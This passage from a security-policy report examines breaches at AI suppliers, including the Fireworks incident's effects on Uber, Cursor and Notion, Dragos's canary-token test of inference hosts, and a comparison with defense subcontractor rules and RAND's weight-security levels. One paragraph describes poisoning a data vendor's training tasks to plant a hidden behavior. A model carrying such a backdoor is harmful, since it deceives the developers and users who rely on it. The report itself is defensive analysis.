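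Uber's own alerts never went off, probably because the attacker used a valid login and appeared to be the supplier doing its job. To tell the two apart, Uber would have needed an alert for unusual use, such as access from an unexpected location or an unusual number of records copied.

Cursor makes an AI coding tool, and its losses spread furthest. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company describes a chain of events:

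1. Cursor kept records of coding sessions in a storage area that Fireworks could read, and issued Fireworks a key to it. The users had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on their sessions.
2. The attacker obtained the key and copied the records, most of which dated from 2025.
3. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, which held archived source code, support emails and more credentials.
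4. With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the store from which Cursor's users download add-ons. The copies were there for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users may have received them.

The key that Cursor gave Fireworks was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change the session records, but the credentials in those records weren't limited to read-only access. The attacker distributed malware under Anthropic's name, although Anthropic had no part in the breach. Cursor says the attacker didn't reach its production systems or the software it ships. It traces the attack to Fireworks but accepts that the incident involved data Cursor had shared and credentials Cursor had issued.

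Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify AI chats so that customers could see how they were using Notion's AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how the company learned of its loss in stages. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks the day after. On 6 November Fireworks said customer data might be involved too, and two days later it confirmed what the attackers had reached.

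Notion acted quickly each time, but it relied on Fireworks to tell it what had been taken, and deleting the originals could not remove any copies. Most of the chats were not labeled with their author or workspace, but this protects users less if they had typed in a name or password. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its AI.

The three companies all point to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the public statements confirms a single intrusion behind all three losses.

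### What narrower permissions would have changed

David advises companies to restrict every key they give a supplier, send it as little data as possible, and practice cutting off the supplier's access. These measures would have helped the three customers to different degrees.

Where possible, Cursor has since restricted suppliers' credentials to their intended locations, so that a stolen one fails elsewhere. This stops a thief who tries the credential from their own computer, but does less against one who is already on the supplier's machines, as the attacker was at Fireworks on 24 October. Credentials that expire after an hour have a similar weakness. They are useless to someone who finds one a month later, but an intruder who stays inside the supplier's network can take each new one.

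Reducing the data that a key gives access to limits what both kinds of thief can take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Uber's supplier needed 1,000 license records a day for its work, and that Uber deleted each day's batch after a week. Someone with a valid login on 7 October would have found about 7,000 records, 5% of the number actually exposed. Most of Cursor's session records were at least nine months old. Cursor may have had a reason to keep them, since it used them to analyze past sessions, but it could have searched them for passwords before sharing them. It has since expanded its scanning for such secrets.

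Different permissions on a key wouldn't have protected Notion's transcripts, because they were already at Fireworks. Notion could only have protected them by sending less data or having Fireworks delete each transcript after classifying it. Leaving off the writers' names was one way of sending less, and it limited the damage when the attackers got the files.

The keys in the evaluation settings are easier to restrict. A test job that reads one file can have a key that opens only that file. If the job calls a paid AI service, the customer can often set a spending limit, which would make the key less useful for LLMjacking. This takes more work, because a company with 50 jobs would have 50 keys to issue and replace, and engineers in a hurry may prefer one key that opens everything.

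### Two million planted secrets

Fireworks discovered its intruder itself, but three other hosting companies learned of their breaches from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which Dragos put false secrets, known as canary tokens, into about two million AI prompts. Moore's team sent the prompts to widely used services from July to November 2026.

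The secrets included web links, passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each secret went into a single prompt to a single provider, and *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the secrets existed nowhere else.

Suppose that on 3 September the team asks a model at one host to correct a short program containing one of the keys. On 5 September somebody logs in to the empty account with that key. The team can tell, without any access to the host's systems, which prompt leaked, which host received it and when it leaked, to within two days.

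The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers in the largest breach took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. The same systems handled real customers' requests, so Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

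In these cases, the attackers reached prompts and any credentials inside them. Their behavior suggests that they wanted access to other systems, which fits ordinary crime better than spying on AI research, although a spy might also test credentials to see which systems they open.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. The resellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). These resellers tried to log in to the researchers' test servers with passwords from the prompts.

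### Why a questionnaire would have missed the breaches

Companies often vet suppliers by questionnaire, asking, for example, whether they have had a breach in the past year. In September 2026 all three hosts could have answered no in good faith, because none knew of a breach. A questionnaire can collect only what the supplier knows and is willing to tell. A planted key can reveal a breach the supplier doesn't know about, because it triggers an alarm when the thief uses it.

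The test needed many prompts because the key planted in any one of them was unlikely to expose a thief. If an intruder copies one request in every 1,000 and tries one in ten of the keys found, each planted key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. The chance of at least one alarm is then about 1% with 100 keys, 63% with 10,000 and more than 99% with 50,000. The length of the test also mattered, because the attackers in the largest breach took requests in bursts. A tester who sent all 50,000 prompts in one afternoon could miss an intruder who was active only the following week.

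Unused planted credentials don't prove that a host is safe. An intruder who only wanted to read a rival's research could copy every prompt without trying the credentials. Planted credentials are therefore much better at detecting thieves who want access than spies who only copy data. Estimating an industry breach rate from the three breaches would also require the number of hosts tested.

A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence than a login, because software may open links automatically. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or retention. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said that similar activity on its own systems came from security monitoring that extracted links from some requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It has turned this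 off on the routes where it confirmed the problem and, apart from the opened links, found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. The explanation is plausible, but the monitoring still stored parts of requests that customers had marked for no retention.

Companies can also plant false keys in the data they share, which set off an alarm when someone tries them. The attacker who copied Cursor's session records used credentials found in them. If the records had held 20 real keys and 80 false ones, and the attacker had tried them in random order, the first attempt would have had an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. Cursor would then have had a warning before the attacker got into its staff's tools, but the warning would have helped only if somebody acted on it quickly.

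### OpenRouter removes three providers

A customer might not deal with the host directly. OpenRouter, for example, passes its customers' requests to many hosting companies, so a customer can use all of them through one account. Every company along the way can see the full prompt and answer.

On 22 November, three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter removed three providers. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model). The label means that the provider doesn't routinely store requests after answering them. Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

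By 1 December OpenRouter hadn't named the providers it removed, and Dragos hadn't named the ones that were breached. The two groups may not be the same, since OpenRouter was also acting on evidence that some providers weren't following their own data policies. Secrecy may have encouraged the providers to cooperate, but it means that customers who use those hosts directly get no warning.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its providers, and an endpoint must pass a check before it gets the label back. This is an improvement on taking a provider's word, but the label still can't protect against theft. An intruder inside a host can copy a request as it arrives, before the host can delete it, and some of the prompts stolen in Dragos's test had been marked for zero retention.

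### Suppliers that measure and test

Other suppliers need less access. Mixpanel, an analytics company that worked for OpenAI and had a breach in November 2025, measures how people use websites and apps, which doesn't require model weights or the text of anyone's prompts. Even so, a list of a developer's customers and their email addresses would help an attacker email those customers while posing as the developer.

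Testing companies have to use a model, sometimes before its release, but they can often do so through the developer's own systems without getting a copy of the weights. In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that the three companies shared a testing contractor linked to incidents at all of them in 2026.

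## Where the comparison between defense subcontractors and AI suppliers holds

The breaches at Mercor and Fireworks resemble the thefts from defense contractors, because in each case a company gave sensitive material to a supplier and someone stole it from the supplier. But AI suppliers differ a great deal. A data vendor has much in common with the machine shop, while a cloud company that stores a developer's model weights has very little.

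### The two supply chains side by side

| | Defense subcontractors | AI developers' suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier needs | The full drawing of the part it makes | Instructions and tasks, prompts, or use of a model; weights only if it stores or runs the model |
| How many firms hold it | About 128,000 handle CUI, by the Pentagon's forecast, and dozens may hold one file | No public count; probably very few for the weights of a closed model |
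| Size | About two thirds are small | From individuals reselling AI services to the largest cloud companies |
| Who can impose rules | The Pentagon, through clauses that pass from tier to tier | Mostly each customer, through its own contract |
| Who pays for security | The supplier first, though it may raise its prices; the NSA offers some free services | The supplier first, or a customer that provides its own platform |

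In both chains, sensitive material leaves the company best able to protect it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists vendors with access to a developer's information as a separate route for attackers, who can take the data without accessing the developer's network. Its examples include services that store code, security tools that read it, and consultants who manage cloud spending. The precedents it cites come from outside AI. In one, hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US government's personnel office, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

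Buyers in both chains also know little about companies beyond their direct suppliers, and the second Fireworks intrusion came through a company one step further away. RAND describes a similar case from 2022, when Lapsus$, the gang that later claimed Mercor's data, got into the login-management company Okta through one of Okta's vendors and gained access to 366 companies.

Defense subcontractors and AI suppliers can both serve rival customers. Mercor works for competing AI developers, and the Australian firm held data from several weapons programs with different primes. The two supply chains differ more at the top. The Pentagon loses if a thief takes any American weapon drawing, whichever prime sent it, so it has a reason to protect them all. No AI developer has the same reason to pay for protecting its rivals' tasks at Mercor.

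The two chains also differ in what the supplier sends back. The machine shop returns a metal housing that an inspector can measure against the drawing, while a data vendor returns material that goes into the model. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that a few carefully made training examples can create a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. An intruder at a data vendor could do harm without stealing anything, for example by changing the scoring criteria for the lease tasks so they reward an invented court case. The developer can check samples, but a subtle change to a few tasks among thousands is harder to find than a hole drilled in the wrong place. Nothing in Mercor's account suggests that its intruder tried this.

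### Most suppliers never need the weights

The shop needs the drawing to cut the housing, but a lawyer can write lease tasks for a model without its weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly for this reason. Many people use a model, but few need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can give them an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights.

The size of a model's file also makes it harder to steal. For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a server that limits how much data can leave it, with a quota of perhaps 1 gigabyte a month per person. Some leading models were already 1 terabyte or larger in 2024. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the file or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. Copying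 a tenth of the file would take about eight years, which is still long enough for the model to become obsolete.

The same limit would hardly slow a thief at a data vendor, who could copy the 100,000 tasks in the earlier example in two months. A thief could copy a single drawing in a single transfer.

A follow-up report from RAND covers algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design knowledge behind better models. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A project manager at a data vendor may pick up some of this knowledge by doing the job. So the best-developed advice on AI security is about protecting weights, which most suppliers never hold, and the material they do hold is harder to protect.

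### The cloud companies that hold weights

A cloud company that stores and runs a closed model does need the model's weights. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are often larger than the developers they host, and they have far more security staff than any machine shop. They also build their own AI models, so a developer's host can be its competitor.

Moving data to a larger company can improve its security. RAND notes that organizations get many protections just by using a modern cloud provider. But it also cites hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key, used it to forge logins, and got into accounts at dozens of organizations. A weakness at one large host can expose many customers, as it did at RSA, and the customers can't fix it themselves.

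A developer that depends on a cloud company's chips also has less bargaining power than a prime has over a small shop. The prime can stop sending drawings to a shop that fails a security check, but the developer can't easily switch providers and may have to accept the security the cloud company sells.

Cloud companies' standard service may not be secure enough for model weights. RAND recommends that developers guard against criminal syndicates by storing weights on machines they don't share with other organizations, but cloud machines are commonly shared. Stopping most operations by leading state hackers would require keeping the developer's hardware in at least a room of its own. RAND suspected that the standard service couldn't meet all the conditions for this level of protection, though a custom arrangement might.

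Encrypting the stored weights doesn't fully solve the problem, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The chip creates a key inside a protected area and keeps it there. Only code that the developer has approved can run in that area, where it decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer. The host's staff then can't read the weights, even though they run the building.

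The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported this approach, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use, and the versions for AI chips didn't protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Progress since then is hard to judge. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

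### What security proposals require of suppliers

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Its requirements for suppliers grow stricter at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The developer checks the reputation of important software |
| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | The developer's security team reviews every new vendor |
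| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Any supplier that could reach sensitive material matches the developer's own security; no third-party service has access to the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Only software that has passed a thorough security review runs on devices with access |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software and hardware come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source |

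The matching rule at Level 3 applies to all sensitive material, not only weights, so Mercor would have to be as secure as OpenAI to hold OpenAI's tasks. This resembles Senator Manchin's demand for one standard throughout the weapons supply chain, except that the developer would set the standard and check that suppliers meet it.

RAND describes the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not a mandatory standard. The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

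Developers have voluntary frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tie the safeguards on a model to the danger it poses. When RAND looked at such frameworks in 2024, they didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures, let alone for suppliers. That finding is too old to show what developers require of their suppliers now. The Mercor case offers some more recent evidence of practice, since many customers kept the work on their own platforms, but it isn't known whether a policy required this.

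The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) pays more attention to suppliers. It recommends "know your supplier" practices, in which an organization makes sure that every other company in its AI supply chain guards against ordinary data risks and those specific to AI. This advice is sensible for a developer's direct vendors. Further down the chain, the developer would face the same problem that prime contractors have long had with suppliers that don't want to name their own suppliers.

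### The AI provision in the fiscal 2026 defense act

One Pentagon rule, the safeguarding clause, already covers some AI suppliers. The clause and its cloud security requirements apply if a company's AI service handles CUI for a defense contractor. But they protect the government's information, not a developer's weights or the tasks the developer has sent to a vendor.

Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then write the requirements into its contract rules. As far as feasible, the framework must be "an extension or augmentation" of existing programs, including CMMC, according to the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The most stringent requirements must give protection similar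 to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. That is a much stricter standard than CMMC, which was built for unclassified information.

The section defines covered technology broadly, to include source code, weights, training methods and the data used to develop a system, but it binds only entities that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host that technology. If the Pentagon buys a model that a developer trained on the lease tasks, those tasks are covered technology. The developer must protect its copy of them, but a data vendor without its own Pentagon agreement has no direct duty to protect the same tasks on its computers.

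The consultancy Elevate reads the section more broadly. Its *AI Framework for CMMC* tells companies that subcontractors handling AI for primes have the same obligations. This isn't in the text of the act. The Pentagon could still impose those obligations by adding a flow-down duty, as it did in the safeguarding clause. The act does require its framework to address supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data.

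Putting the framework into effect could take a long time. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* that the act sets no deadline for doing so and that CMMC itself took years. The Pentagon owed Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026. Elevate reported after that date that the framework still had no deadline, and by then the Pentagon had suspended outside assessments under CMMC, which the framework is supposed to extend. The act also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development. A similar argument led to the CMMC suspension.

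Rules that depend on Pentagon purchases can also miss important developers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced AI agreements with eight companies in May 2026 but left out Anthropic, with which it has a continuing dispute. The lack of an agreement does not make Anthropic's weights less useful to a thief.

The bill Vincent describes, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their weights, confirm every 90 days that the information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The Pentagon would know more about who holds a model than about who holds a missile drawing. But the threshold would leave out smaller contractors, and a data vendor that sells only to developers wouldn't have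 to report. The Pentagon's sharing program also began with companies that already had close ties to the government, and it took more than a decade to open to most others.

Other proposals also start with the developers:

- A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) comes closest to covering suppliers, because it treats a compromise of software, hardware, cloud services or data as a type of incident to report.
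- An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.
- An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, writes Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

No published federal rule appears to cover AI developers' suppliers the way the safeguarding clause covers subcontractors. But the Trump administration hadn't released its framework for advanced AI models by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and that framework may contain supplier requirements.

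### Would clauses and certificates work for AI suppliers?

AI developers can copy flow-down without an act of Congress. OpenAI could require a data vendor to protect its tasks, name every other company that holds them, and put the same terms into those companies' contracts. The chain is often shorter than in defense, where a machine shop may be three or four contracts away from the Pentagon, so a developer could check its main vendors directly.

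Flow-down clauses would fail in a case like the Mercor breach, where the attackers came in through LiteLLM. Such clauses can't bind the makers of free software, because nobody has a contract with them. A developer could instead require its vendor to wait a day before installing new versions of such software and to keep the developer's tasks on machines that don't run it. Either rule might have kept the attackers away from customers' data, and neither requires the cooperation of LiteLLM's maintainers.

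A developer should also be careful about copying the defense deadlines. The safeguarding clause gives a company three days to report an incident, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill uses the same period. Fireworks roughly met that deadline when it warned Uber, but the attacker had already used Uber's login. For stolen keys, a useful clause would require a warning within hours, even if the supplier doesn't yet know which customers are at risk.

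Certification faces a different objection, that it could test defenses against the wrong attacker. RAND places the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC's highest level at Level 3 of its own scale, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. A host that passed the assessment might still lose weights to a foreign intelligence service. That is a good reason not to rely on CMMC for companies that hold the weights of the most capable models. The objection matters less for data vendors and ordinary hosts, because the known attackers at Mercor and Fireworks were criminals.

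The practical problems that stalled CMMC would also be smaller for weights. The Pentagon needed assessors for perhaps 100,000 firms, while a closed model may have only a few hosts. When there are few hosts, improving security at each one also reduces the overall risk by a larger proportion. At the 3% yearly risk used earlier for machine shops, three hosts have about a 9% chance of at least one breach, and halving each host's risk lowers it to about 4%. The same improvement at 30 shops lowered the chance only from 60% to 36%. The true risk at a cloud company is unknown and probably not 3%, but the comparison holds for any small figure.

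Cost would be a weak reason for the biggest vendors to refuse certification. The SBA's highest estimate for a small firm's compliance, $593,800, is 0.03% of Mercor's annualized June revenue. Even if a company of Mercor's size had to spend ten times as much, that would be 0.3%, compared with nearly 10% a year for the machine shop with $2 million in defense sales. One certificate could also replace separate reviews by each of Mercor's customers. But a small testing contractor would face much the same burden as the machine shop, and a developer that required it to get a certificate might have to pay for it.

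### Would supplied services and sharing less work?

Mercor has billions of dollars in revenue, so it can pay for its own web filter and monitoring without taxpayers' help. But it can't buy the government's knowledge of which foreign hackers are interested in data vendors and how they operate. The case for public help is therefore stronger for warnings than for software, except at small suppliers that can't afford a filter or monitoring.

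Current proposals would send those warnings mainly to developers. SC Media reported that one bill would have the NSA work with major AI developers to write a playbook on weaknesses in advanced AI and its supply chains. Another would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they share information about threats such as model theft, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases. Both could help suppliers if developers pass on what they learn. The Pentagon's program restricted such forwarding. Since a warning about attacks on data vendors is of little use if only a developer such as OpenAI can read it, AI developers would need to settle at the start whether they can share warnings with their suppliers.

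Developers can provide a service of their own by having vendors' staff work on the developers' platforms, which act much like enclaves. A data vendor, like a machine shop, might dislike working in a separate system for each customer, but the separation benefits the customers, because an intruder in one developer's platform doesn't get its rivals' tasks. A platform also gives hundreds of outsiders accounts on the developer's systems. The developer would have to keep the platform well separated from the model weights. Otherwise, protecting the tasks would create a new way to reach the weights, which are more valuable.

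Of the defense remedies, sharing less information with suppliers transfers best to AI. A prime contractor can remove unrelated pages from a package, but it can't withhold the dimensions of the housing from the subcontractor that makes it. An AI developer can withhold the model's weights, the product's name and the training results from nearly every supplier.

The remaining material, such as the lease tasks, can still reveal a developer's plans. Splitting the tasks between two vendors wouldn't prevent this. If each vendor has a 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that a thief gets all the tasks falls from 3% to about 0.1%, but the chance that a thief gets at least half of them, which would be enough to reveal the plan, rises to about 6%.

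Deleting finished work is more promising. The machine shop may keep a drawing for years because the prime could order more housings. A data vendor has less need to keep lease tasks once the developer has accepted and paid for them. It might hold them for a few weeks in case of a dispute over quality, and a thief would then find a few weeks' worth of work instead of several years' worth.
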